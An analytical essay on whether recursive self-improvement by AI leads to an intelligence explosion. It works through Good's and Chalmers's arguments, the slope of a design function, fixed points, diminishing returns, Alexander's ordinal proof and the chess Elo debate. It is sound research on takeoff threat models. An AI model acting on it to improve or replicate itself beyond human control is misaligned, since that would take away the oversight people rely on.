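# The slope condition for an intelligence explosion: can self-improving AI run away if each generation gains less than the last?

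## The intelligence explosion argument and the condition it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid increase in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems taking over the work of improving AI. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or builds a successor, and the result is better at doing the same. Mathematicians were discussing versions of the idea by about 1950.

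The idea matters largely because of timing. If AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it over half a century, people could adapt as they went along. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction to the subject, describes a slow case of this kind, with fifty years in which some people are still smarter than the machines and can test them, retest them and build institutions around them. In a fast takeoff the same passage takes months or less. (Writers draw the line in different places, some of them at days or weeks.)

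The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better AI, which builds a better one again. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how much an increase in the designer's ability adds to the ability of the system it designs. The improvements may shrink from one generation to the next, and if they shrink quickly enough, the process levels off. The classic version of the argument leaves out how much each increase adds.

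### Good's argument

The classic version of the argument is a single paragraph in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British statistician, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and would leave human intelligence far behind. He infers that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

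Good's argument, with the steps he skips filled in, starts with people designing the first ultraintelligent machine. That machine is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine better than the best they could design, and therefore better than itself. The second machine is a better designer still, so the third surpasses the second, and so on for as long as greater intelligence brings greater skill in design. A machine might refuse to design its own replacement, as one does in a science fiction story Good mentions, but he points out that it could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

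Even if all of that is right, it follows only that each machine is better than the one before. Whether there is an explosion depends on how much better, because a sequence can rise at every step and still stay below a fixed limit. For example, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on rises forever but never reaches 2. Good does not say how large each improvement would be. The closest he comes to a figure is his remark that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, it is "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. That is an estimate of the price of the first ultraintelligent machine, not of how far its own designs would surpass it.

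Good had made the same jump before. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that an explosion will "clearly" occur once people can put a good enough machine to work designing a better one. He gave the fullest early version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he imagines engineers who first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They educate this last machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good uses "unquestionably" here too, but he applies it to an explosive development in science, and he defines "explosive" in a note as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. One could accept that science would speed up this much and still doubt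 that the machines would go on improving each other for long.

In the same essay, Good considers whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and calls it "odds on" that it has none. Even without a ceiling, though, a line of designers can stall because each adds less than the last. An editor of the volume came closer to this difficulty in a comment printed after the essay, suggesting that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make appreciable progress. The editor was thinking of psychical research, but the same question applies to the design of AI.

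Good's dates were wrong as well. He guessed 1978 in the 1962 essay, and later thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. But a wrong date barely affects an argument about what happens after such a machine exists, and the missing quantity is a more serious problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, quotes Good's paragraph at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and remarks that many people have since questioned it. He treats the subject as a question of growth rates, specifically how much cognitive ability a system gains when it uses the ability it has to make more.

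### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing quantity as an explicit assumption. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets the argument out with three premises:

1. Before long there will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon after that there will be AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. Soon after that there will be AI++, or superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

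Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or unwillingness. In the premises, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although Chalmers thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps.

Chalmers uses Good's reasoning to support the third premise, restating it as a proof by induction. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. One system is *significantly* more intelligent than another if it leads by at least δ. The proof assumes that a significantly more intelligent designer can always build something significantly more intelligent than anything the lesser designer can build. The first AI+ leads its creator by δ, so it can build a system that leads the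 creator's best work by at least δ. Since the creator built the first AI+, the new system leads the first AI+ by at least δ too. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so every generation adds at least δ, and enough generations add up to superintelligence.

The argument depends almost entirely on its middle assumption, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". His more formal version uses ratios. If one designer is 10 per cent more capable than another, the best system it can design must be at least 10 per cent more capable than the other's best. Let δ be the ratio of the first machine's capability to that of its human designers. Each generation then multiplies capability by at least δ, so a hundredfold increase takes at most log 100 / log δ generations,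 rounded up. For a δ of 1.1, that is 49.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system that can keep producing systems of its own type, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. An opponent therefore gains little by pointing out that physics must impose a limit somewhere, and would need to show that returns fall off before superintelligence is reached.

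Chalmers writes that "perhaps the most promising way for an opponent to resist" the argument is to suggest that the proportionality thesis may fail. He gives three ways it might. There may be an upper limit to intelligence, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish. In the third case, beyond a certain point a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent increase at the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on (intelligence would then level off about 21 per cent above its starting point). He later calls diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle", meaning an obstacle that lies in the capacities themselves.

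Chalmers finds proportionality theses fairly plausible, at least on an intuitive measure of intelligence, partly because Turing designed so much more than an average person does. If there is no explosion, he thinks the most likely reason is that people or machines able to build better systems will lack the motivation to do so, or will actively prevent it. But he gives no measurement of how design ability rises with intelligence, so the thesis remains a conjecture, though one that people could in principle test.

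### Level and slope

Let x be a designer's capability on a numerical scale. The design function f(x) gives the capability of the best system that designer can build with a given amount of time and resources. For any capacity G, Chalmers likewise defines G′ as the highest value of G that a system can give to something it creates. We can ask two separate questions about f.

The level condition holds when the designed system is more capable than its designer, so that f(x) exceeds x. The slope of the design function, written f′(x), is how much extra capability the designed system has per extra unit of capability in the designer.

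Suppose the best human designers score 100 on some scale, and the best system they can build scores 110. Suppose also that the slope is one half, so each extra point in the designer adds half a point to the product. The system at 110 is ten points better than its designers, so its product is five points better than theirs, at 115. The system at 115 builds one at 117.5, which builds one at 118.75. Every designer in the line meets the level condition, but no system ever reaches 120. If the slope were one and a half, the same start would lead to 110, 125, 147.5 and 181.25, with larger gains each time.

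Both sequences begin with people at 100 building a machine at 110, so someone who saw only that step could not tell which sequence they were in. They would need to see what the machine built next, or have some other evidence of the slope.

Good's reasoning requires the level condition to hold at the start and the slope to be above zero, so that better designers build better systems. Those two conditions are enough for every generation to surpass the last, and the line that stalls below 120 meets both. Chalmers's assumption about δ is stronger. A designer that leads by δ must produce a system that leads by at least δ, so the slope must average at least one over steps of that size. The line that stalls fails this test because a ten-point lead in the designer becomes a five-point lead in the system it builds. The ratio version sets the corresponding requirement for percentages, which is not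 always equivalent.

People sometimes object to the explosion argument by saying that each generation of AI will be less capable in proportion. This could mean that each system is worse than its designer. If every designer can build only a system 90 per cent as capable as itself, capability falls from 100 to 90, 81 and 73, and recursive self-improvement never begins. Chalmers calls this failure of takeoff, and he thinks people are probably past it for capacities such as programming. The objection could also mean that each system is better than its designer but by a shrinking margin, which is the case of diminishing returns. Here machines do overtake their human designers, possibly by enough to matter a great deal, and the doubt is only about how far they go on. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but different evidence bears on each. An AI that demonstrably built a better AI would refute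 the claim that designed systems are always worse, but not the claim that the margins shrink.

Neither the level condition nor the slope condition specifies how long a generation takes. If each took a decade, a sequence with a slope well above one could still take a century to reach a remarkable level of intelligence. Chalmers's conclusion has a time limit of "within decades", so it could come true without a fast takeoff. He distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster processors make designers faster and so keep shortening the design cycle, and he notes that either could happen without the other. He also argues that, even with diminishing returns, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

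### Two forerunners

The mathematician John von Neumann had identified a similar threshold in lectures he gave in 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Von Neumann was puzzled that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that complexity must fall from maker to product, yet living things have descended from far simpler ones. He proposed a critical size below which automata can build only automata simpler than themselves. Above it, the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. He guessed that the critical number of elementary parts was in the millions, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to measure "complication". His threshold concerns the level condition, since it marks where a maker can begin to match or surpass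 itself. It does not specify how large the later gains would be.

The mathematician Alan Turing drew a comparison that is closer to the slope condition. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) likens a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor, and an idea to a neutron entering it from outside. The disturbance dies away in a pile below the critical size, but in a large enough pile it grows until it destroys the pile. He suggests that most human minds are subcritical, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea they receive. A small proportion are supercritical and may turn a single idea into a whole theory, with secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. He then asks whether a machine could be supercritical. The outcome depends on how much each addition produces in turn, and the dividing line is at one, as in Chalmers's assumption about δ. But Turing's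 chain consists of ideas within a single mind, and nothing in the comparison makes that mind better at having them. He presented the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than as evidence.

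## What repeated design does when the slope is above, at or below one

Suppose a group of designers builds a system, that system builds the next, and so on, each with the same time and resources. If the original designers have capability x₀, the first system has capability f(x₀), the second has f(f(x₀)), and so on. Mathematicians call this iterating the function and write it as x(n+1) = f(x(n)), where n counts the generations. The capability of every system then depends only on x₀ and the shape of f.

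### When the slope is constant

The simplest case is a slope s that is the same at every level of capability. A designer that is 10 points more capable then builds a system that is 10s points more capable, so each gain is s times the one before. If the first gain is g, the next ones are sg, s²g, s³g and so on.

When s is below one, these gains add up to a finite total T. Multiplying every gain by s produces the same list without its first entry, so sT = T − g, and therefore

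T = g / (1 − s).

If people at 100 build a system at 110, the first gain is 10. With a slope of one half, the total rise is 10 / (1 − 0.5), or 20, which is why the line described earlier approaches 120 but never reaches it. The table shows the results for other slopes from the same start.

| Slope | First three gains | Capability after 10 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5 | 120.0 | 120 |
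| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1 | 165.1 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 10, 9.9, 9.8 | 195.6 | 1,100 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 200 | none |
| 1.01 | 10, 10.1, 10.2 | 204.6 | none |
| 1.5 | 10, 15, 22.5 | 1,233 | none |

With a slope of 0.99, every generation gains less than the last and the line levels off, just as a sceptic would predict. But it levels off at eleven times the capability of the people who started it. A bounded rise can be very large, and anyone who wants to argue that diminishing gains make AI manageable needs the slope to be well below one, or the first gain to be small. (With a first gain of 1 instead of 10, the same slope leads only to 200.)

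The table also shows that these cases would be hard to tell apart early on. After ten generations, slopes of 0.99, 1 and 1.01 have produced systems at about 196, 200 and 205. The first will approach a limit, the second will add 10 points per generation forever, and the third will grow exponentially. With a slope of 0.99, covering half the distance to the limit takes 69 generations.

Capability that "runs away" is still finite after any finite number of generations, even when the slope is far above one. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this holds however fast the gains grow. If each system adds the square of its own capability, capability grows doubly exponentially, but it never becomes infinite at a particular date unless the generations get shorter and shorter.

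### When the gains are percentages

People more often describe progress in percentages, which can be summed in a similar way. Chalmers's shrinking gains of 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on add up to 20 per cent. Because they compound, his line levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

Chalmers stipulates a series in which the percentage gain halves each time. The log slope, which economists call an elasticity, is more convenient to work with. It is the percentage rise in the designed system's capability for each one per cent rise in the designer's. A design function with a constant log slope e has the form f(x) = kxᵉ, where k is the capability of the system that a designer of capability 1 can build.

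If k = 2 and human designers start at a capability of 1, they build a system at 2, which is one doubling. Each later generation gains e times as many doublings as the one before, so when e is below 1 the total approaches 1 / (1 − e) doublings, by the same reasoning as before. If e is 0.5, the total is two doublings and capability levels off at 4. If e is 0.9, the total is ten doublings and the limit is 1,024. If e is 0.99, the total is a hundred doublings and the limit is about 10³⁰, which is a ceiling only in a technical sense. At e = 1, capability doubles every generation forever.

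The slope and the log slope can point in opposite directions for a long time. When e is 0.9 the percentage gains shrink from the start, from 100 per cent to 87 to 75. Measured in points, though, the gains grow, from 1 to 1.7 to 2.8, and they go on growing until the nineteenth generation, when capability is around 400. Someone plotting points would report acceleration while someone plotting percentages reported a slowdown, and both would be right. (Which scale to use is a separate problem.)

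Science fiction writer Ramez Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* in effect proposes a log slope of one half. He starts from computational chemistry, where the problems are still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. The fastest approximate methods need computation that grows with the square of the problem's size. If designing minds is like that, a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the work to design.

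When Naam first published this argument in early 2014, he divided by √2 where he should have multiplied. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the original sentence, in which an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. On that calculation, capability would rise from 1 for the team to 2 for the first AI, then fall to about 1.4 for the next. But the team at 1 has already built a system at 2, so a better designer with the same resources should be able to build at least another system at 2.

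Designing a mind of intelligence y takes work proportional to y², and a designer of intelligence x does work proportional to x in the time available. A designer at 1 can build a system at 2, so y² = 4x, or y = 2√x. A designer at 2 therefore builds a system at 2.83, which builds one at 3.36, then 3.67, and later systems approach 4. Naam's updated post correctly gives these gains as percentages. The AI builds a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, that successor builds one 19 per cent more intelligent, and the process levels off at twice the first AI's intelligence.

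Naam concludes from both versions that there is no takeoff, but they describe very different outcomes. In the mistaken version no machine ever improves on the first one, so the level condition fails. In the corrected version every machine is better than its designer, and the last ones are four times as intelligent as the whole team that began the process. Whether that outcome is reassuring depends on what a machine four times as intelligent as a team of AI researchers could do.

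In a follow-up post, which Gwern also quotes, Naam presents a reader's graphs for several kinds of difficulty and concludes that almost any non-linear difficulty rules out a runaway. That is correct for this model, but the ceiling varies widely. If the work rises with the cube of intelligence, the ceiling is 2.8. If it rises with the power 1.1, also non-linear, the ceiling is 2,048. Even if the work rises exponentially with intelligence (multiplying by about 2.7 for each extra unit), capability still climbs from 1 to about 3.1.

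A lot depends on the exponent, which Naam takes from chemistry by analogy. Nobody has measured it for the design of minds. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, a reply to Naam, compares the question to Drake's equation for extraterrestrial life, where the answer depends on a series of probabilities that are not known precisely. Gwern objects that theorems about the difficulty of computation usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of an intractable problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length.

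Gwern's other main objection is that Naam holds resources fixed, while a capable AI could obtain more computers. If the work available doubles with each generation for reasons unrelated to the designer's intelligence, the line in Naam's corrected model runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and never levels off, although the log slope is still one half. This growth comes from the extra resources and would stop when they stopped growing, but it shows that a low slope by itself does not rule out a long period of rapid progress.

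### Where the line stops

Each line that levels off approaches a fixed point, a capability at which a designer can only build a system as capable as itself. On a graph of the designed system's capability against the designer's, the fixed points are where the curve of f meets the diagonal.

As long as better designers build better systems, no line can climb past a fixed point. A designer at the fixed point can build only its equal, so a designer below it cannot build anything higher than that. A line that starts by rising therefore climbs towards the nearest fixed point above it. If there is none, it grows without limit. (This assumes that f has no sudden breaks.)

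A slope above one gives an explosion and a slope below one gives a plateau, provided the slope is constant and the first system is better than its designers. People often leave out these conditions, but if the slope varies or the first system is worse than its designers, either claim can be false.

For example, let f(x) = x²/100, which has a fixed point at 100 and a slope of 2 there. Designers who start at 101 build a system at 102, which builds one at 104, then 108, 117 and 137, and the eighth system is at about 1,280. Designers who start at 99 have almost the same slope, 1.98, but they build a system at 98, which builds one at 96, then 92, 85 and 72, and the eighth system is at about 8. A steep slope magnifies differences between designers on either side of the fixed point, so those who start below it produce systems that fall further below it with each generation.

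A slope above one is not sufficient for an explosion, because the level condition must also hold. If it holds at the start and the slope is at least one from there upwards, every gain is at least as large as the first, so growth has no limit. The fixed point at 100 in this example works like von Neumann's critical size for automata.

This distinction has come up in online discussion, where one writer called the slope a "feedback constant". If a designer with an IQ of 1,000 can design a brain with an IQ of 1,010, and a designer at 1,001 can design one at 1,012, the feedback constant is two. (The original gives the last figure as 10012, evidently a slip.) The writer also noticed that a constant of two doesn't guarantee that anyone can build a brain better than their own. Someone with an IQ of 100 might be able to design a brain with an IQ of 10, and someone at 101 a brain at 12. The constant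 is again two, but both brains are less intelligent than their designers, so the process of improvement can't start. The writer added the opposite case, in which the constant is below one and people can build minds more intelligent than their own, but no explosion follows.

If the constant stays at one half, say, an extra IQ point leads to only two extra points in total, however long the process goes on. Another participant objected that a constant between zero and one would make growth linear rather than stop it, but linear growth needs a constant of exactly one. The participant was right that the constant may differ at every level of intelligence, which matters because a varying slope can stay below one without producing a ceiling.

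### Gains that shrink without reaching a limit

Suppose a system at level x designs a successor at level f(x) = x + 1/x. Each system then adds less than the one before, and a system at 100 adds only a hundredth of a point. The slope is 1 − 1/x², which is below one everywhere. But 1/x is never zero, so there is no fixed point and the levels rise without limit.

The square of the new capability is x² + 2 + 1/x², so the square rises by slightly more than 2 each generation. For large n, capability after n generations is roughly √(2n). A line that starts at 1 needs about 5,000 generations to reach 100 and about 500,000 to reach 1,000. Ord finds the same square-root growth in the continuous version of this case.

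A limit is guaranteed if the slope never exceeds some fixed number s that is below one. This is a slightly stronger condition than a slope below one. Each gain is then at most s times the one before, so if the first gain is g, the total rise is at most g / (1 − s). Mathematicians say that such a slope is bounded away from one. The function x + 1/x fails this test because its slope keeps rising and eventually passes 0.9, 0.99 and every other number below one.

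The slope only has to stay at or below s between the starting point and the limit that the formula gives, because the line never gets past that limit. If the line starts at 100, the first gain is 10 and the slope is at most 0.9 between 100 and 200, then the slope above 200 makes no difference, however large it is. This makes the sceptic's task easier, since the sceptic only has to show that the slope is low enough within that range. But help from outside, such as a human discovery or a large increase in computing power, could carry the line past the limit into a region where it takes off.

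In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) expects AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubts that its intelligence will then grow exponentially. One of his arguments is diminishing returns. Most AI systems so far, he writes, have improved easily at first and then with great difficulty. An AI might improve itself an infinite number of times and still stay below some bound. For example, if each generation improves by half as much as the one before, he says the system would never more than double its overall intelligence.

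Walsh is right that there is a bound, but if each gain is half the one before, the total gain is limited to twice the first gain. This doubles the system's intelligence only if the first gain is half the starting level. If the first gain is 10 per cent of the starting level, the system ends 20 per cent above that level, and if the first gain is 100 per cent, it ends at three times that level. Walsh's ratio of one half is also just an illustration. He cites a general experience of low-hanging fruit in AI, which makes shrinking gains plausible, but we can't infer from it how quickly they shrink from one self-designed generation to the next.

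Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that returns can diminish forever and still add up to infinity. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose sum eventually exceeds any number. This shows that shrinking gains don't imply a limit, but it doesn't address Walsh's example, where each gain is half the last. In the harmonic series, the ratio of each term to the one before it approaches one, so later gains hardly shrink from one generation to the next.

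The harmonic series would also be a poor model for a fast takeoff. Suppose people with a capability of 100 build a system at 110, and the later gains are 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on. Capability passes 200 only in generation 12,367, and reaching 1,100 would take more than 10⁴³ generations. An intelligence explosion needs a large rise within a reasonable number of generations, but the rise doesn't have to continue forever. The line with a slope of 0.99 meets that standard far better than the harmonic series, even though only the line has a ceiling.

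Yampolskiy adds that a self-improving system might make discoveries of growing importance, and concludes that it is "just as possible" that returns will not diminish. The first claim is reasonable, but he gives no reason to think the two outcomes are equally likely. In earlier work, which he quotes in the same paper, he expected improvements to become rarer and less significant after an initial phase.

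Some people who discuss AI online defend a view similar to Walsh's, called the "hard intelligence hypothesis". The hypothesis is that returns on intelligence rise less than proportionally to the resources used to raise it, including the designer's own intelligence. They infer that the gap between successive systems will narrow, perhaps from 50 points to 20 a few generations later, and that each system will take longer to build. They still expect a vastly superhuman system eventually, but only after a long time.

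The gaps between generations don't necessarily narrow when gains grow less than in proportion to the designer's capability. Suppose the gain is the square root of the designer's capability, so that f(x) = x + √x. A designer four times as capable then adds only twice as much. But the gains still grow, from 10 points for a designer at 100 to 10.5 for its successor and 11 for the next. After a hundred generations, capability reaches about 3,500, compared with 1,100 if every gain had stayed at 10. The gaps narrow only if better designers add fewer points than worse ones, which is a much stronger claim than the hypothesis of less-than-proportional gains.

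### A jump and then a ceiling

A realistic design function probably has different slopes in different places. Very weak designers can build almost nothing, so f would be nearly flat at first. It might then rise steeply once designers could understand their own workings, and flatten again as the remaining improvements became hard to find, which would make the graph S-shaped.

One function with this shape is f(x) = 1000x² / (x² + 90,000). It has a fixed point at 100, where the slope is 1.8, and another at 900, where the slope is 0.2. Designers who start at 90 build a system at about 83, which builds one at 70, and later systems keep falling toward zero. Designers who start at 110 build a system at 119, and the systems after it reach 135, 168, 240, 389, 627, 814, 880 and 896.

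The gains in this line grow from 9 points to 238 and then fall to 16. Capability rises about eightfold, most of it within four generations. Someone who watched the first five generations might reasonably expect an endless explosion, because each gain was roughly twice the last, while someone who saw only the last three would conclude that returns had always diminished steeply. The line is consistent with Walsh's view because it has a ceiling. It might also fit the concern about a fast takeoff, because people would have had little time to react.

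Measuring the slope at the present level of capability therefore cannot show what will happen later. Ord makes this point about a related quantity, the percentage rise in the speed of progress for each one per cent rise in capability. He thinks a value above one over some range is evidence for explosive growth, and a value below one is evidence against it. But the evidence is limited either way, because faster growth at one level of capability can make up for slower growth at another. Evidence about how the slope is changing, or where the ceiling might be, would help more than a single estimate of the slope.

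Ord also lists several kinds of ceiling, most of them well below perfect intelligence. The hardware might reach the limits of silicon, the algorithms might reach the limits of neural networks, or the training data might lack information that a system needs. Self-improvement might also stall before reaching any of these ceilings because of limitations in the AI that began it. Walsh sees no reason to suppose human intelligence is near the limit, but little reason to suppose the limit is far above us either.

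Another of Walsh's arguments would make the design function almost flat. He objects that being intelligent enough to do a task is different from being able to improve one's intelligence at it, and points out that deep learning had transformed speech recognition without improving deep learning itself. If greater capability added nothing to skill in design, the slope would be zero. Every designer would build the same system, so capability would rise once and then stop. Walsh's example dates from 2016 and is now out of date. Ord lists later cases in which AI has found faster ways to multiply matrices and helped to write the code for new AI systems. These cases show that AI can contribute to design, so the slope may not be zero, but they do not show how far above zero it is.

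### A proof that no designer can surpass itself

The examples so far assume that a designer can sometimes build something better than itself. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) gives a mathematical argument that this may be impossible. If the argument were correct, the slope would hardly matter, because the level condition would always fail.

Alexander considers an idealised machine that sits in an empty room for ever and lists every theorem it knows. He measures its intelligence with ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and, much later, ω × 2 and ω². In Alexander's system, a computer program can stand for an ordinal. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, a program that prints only that program stands for 1, and a program that prints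 all the programs for finite numbers stands for ω. The machine's score is the smallest ordinal greater than all those for which it knows a program.

The central theorem concerns two machines, A and B. Alexander says that A "totally endorses" B if A knows the code that generates B's knowledge and also knows that B is truthful. In that case, A can find the program that lists every ordinal program B recognises. Because B is truthful, everything on the list is genuine, so the program that produces the list itself stands for an ordinal greater than all of B's. A therefore knows this larger ordinal and gets a higher score than B.

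Alexander applies this to design. A designer presumably knows the code of the machine it designs, and if it wants an intelligent machine, it will try not to build one that believes mathematical falsehoods. So it totally endorses the machine and must have a higher score than the machine. Scores would fall with each generation, and because no sequence of ordinals can fall forever, the sequence of machines would have to end. Even if the scores don't measure intelligence, there is no infinite sequence of such machines in which each totally endorses the next.

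The mathematics has no obvious flaw, but its application depends on the extremely demanding assumption of total endorsement. Under that assumption, the designer knows that nothing its machine will ever accept, over an eternity of reasoning, is false. Wanting the machine to be truthful does not give the designer that knowledge. People who build AI systems today have nothing like this assurance about their products, and there is no reason an AI would need it before building a successor.

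Without that assumption the obstacle disappears. A program can print a copy of its own code, so a machine can build its equal. Alexander cites a result by the logician William Reinhardt that no such machine can totally endorse itself, but a machine can make a copy without endorsing it. The machine could then add to the copy a mathematical principle that it suspects is true but cannot prove. If the principle is true and strong enough, the new machine scores higher than its designer.

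It is more natural to read the theorem as a limit on checking. If a designer builds a machine that surpasses it on this scale, the designer cannot know both the machine's code and that the machine is truthful. That would be important to anyone who hoped each generation of AI could certify the next, but it would not stop a designer from building the next generation.

Alexander recognises some of these limits and claims only that an explosion is "not a foregone conclusion". He allows that two machines could get round the theorem if each wrote half of a third machine's code and kept that half secret from the other. He also considers a machine that learns from the world after its designer has finished it. He answers that we could tell the designer everything the new machine has observed and then compare the two. But that compares the machine with a designer that has been given the machine's experience,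 when the question was whether the machine could surpass the designer as it originally was.

The scores also don't measure speed. Alexander's machines have unlimited time to list what they know, whereas a design function describes what a designer can build with a given amount of time and resources. A machine that proved the same theorems as its designer, but a million times faster, would get the same score.

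## How the measure of capability changes the slope

Suppose each system is twice as capable as its designer. The design function is f(x) = 2x, so the slope is 2. On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, each system scores one point more than its designer, so the slope is 1. The same systems have growing gains on the first scale and constant gains on the second.

A change of scale can also lower the slope below 1. If each system scores 10 points more than its designer, the slope is 1. On a logarithmic scale the slope is x / (x + 10), where x is the designer's score, so it is always below 1. It is 0.91 for a designer at 100 and 0.99 for a designer at 1,000. Intelligence has no natural scale, so whether the slope is above 1 depends on the scale we choose.

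### What changes and what survives

Suppose a second scale gives the score y = g(x) to a system that scores x on the first. The function g has to be smooth, with a slope above zero, so that better systems score higher on both scales. The slope of the design function on the new scale is then

f′(x) × g′(f(x)) / g′(x).

The fraction is the amount the new scale stretches the old one near the designed system, divided by the amount it stretches it near the designer. A logarithmic scale stretches the old one by 1/x at capability x. If each system designs one twice as capable as itself, the stretching at the designed system is half that at the designer, so the slope of 2 becomes 1. For any design function f, the slope on a logarithmic scale is x f′(x) / f(x), which is the log slope.

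The slope stays the same if the new scale stretches the old one by the same factor everywhere, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. The slope condition therefore makes sense on an interval scale, where one extra unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale.

The log slope also needs a true zero. Suppose people score 100 and build a system that scores 110. If we add 1,000 to every score, the gain is still 10 points, but it falls from 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Chalmers's argument about differences in intelligence therefore needs an interval scale, and his version about ratios also needs a true zero.

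Switching to another smooth scale that keeps the systems in the same order doesn't change whether a designer can build something better than itself, or which capability levels are fixed points. It also doesn't change the slope at a fixed point. The designer and the system it designs are equally capable there, so the new scale stretches changes in both by the same factor, and the factors cancel. For example, the line that stalls below 120 has a slope of one half everywhere on the original scale. On a logarithmic scale, its slope is 0.45 for designers at 100 but rises to exactly one half at 120.

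Away from a fixed point, the slope can be almost anything, depending on the scale we use. If we score the systems at 110, 115, 117.5 and so on by generation, as 1, 2, 3, the slope is 1, and if we score them 2, 4, 8, it is 2. Both scales rank the systems correctly, and we could smoothly fill in scores for capability levels between those of the systems. The scales fail only at 120, where the scores become infinite.

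So a change of scale can even make a limit disappear. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls two measures "similar" when one grows without bound if and only if the other does. Capability and its logarithm are similar, so a line that levels off on one must level off on the other. In the line that stalls, generation number and capability are not similar, because generation number grows forever while capability stays below 120. Whether growth would become infinite by a finite date depends on generation times, but the answer is the same for any two similar measures. One of them can still grow faster than exponentially while the other does not.

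We can avoid the problem by asking how many generations, or how many months, separate one identifiable system from another, because the answer is the same on every scale. People could therefore recognise a fast takeoff without a numerical measure of intelligence if they could tell when AI had reached human level and when it had gone far beyond it. They do need a scale to predict a takeoff from a slope.

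### The dispute about chess

In a series of posts for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten used the record of computer chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. The ratings of the best programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power grew exponentially and the performance of algorithms grew in much the same way.

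Felten concluded that exponential growth in the inputs had produced only linear growth in skill. He suggested that if designing machines is like playing chess, machine intelligence might improve at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. It would then grow roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than linear growth. He admitted that nobody knows whether design is like chess in this way, but found it "very plausible" from his study of how difficulty grows in computation.

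Some readers objected that linear gains in Elo are really exponential gains in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agrees that exponentiating the ratings gives another system, which he calls ExpElo, that predicts results just as well. Measured in ExpElo, the same programs improved exponentially. He still considers Elo the natural measure, because chess officials adopted it long before this debate and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

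Ord considers the exponentiated version more fundamental. The underlying model gives each player a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Elo is the logarithm of this strength, with constants added to match an older rating system. A gain of 400 points means ten times the strength. Felten's figure of 50 points a year for the average improvement therefore means that strength grows by about 33 per cent a year.

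Ord's point shows that the straight line depends on the rating system, so the line alone isn't evidence of diminishing returns. Returns could still be diminishing on the strength scale, though. Felten puts the growth of computing power at 60 per cent a year. If that growth produced 33 per cent more strength, the log slope from computing power to strength was about 0.6, or about half that if better algorithms contributed equally. If a power of 0.6 replaced the logarithm in Felten's model, intelligence would grow as T to the power 2.5, which is much faster than T log T but still slower than exponential.

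Strength is also a flawed measure of skill, because the odds of winning depend on how sharply the contest separates the competitors as well as on how good they are. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10 per cent more productive than Bob and that both apply for the same jobs. An employer who can reliably detect a 1 per cent difference will nearly always choose Alice, so her strength in this contest will be far greater than Bob's. If the employer is a poor judge of applicants, their strengths will be much closer, although their productivity hasn't changed.

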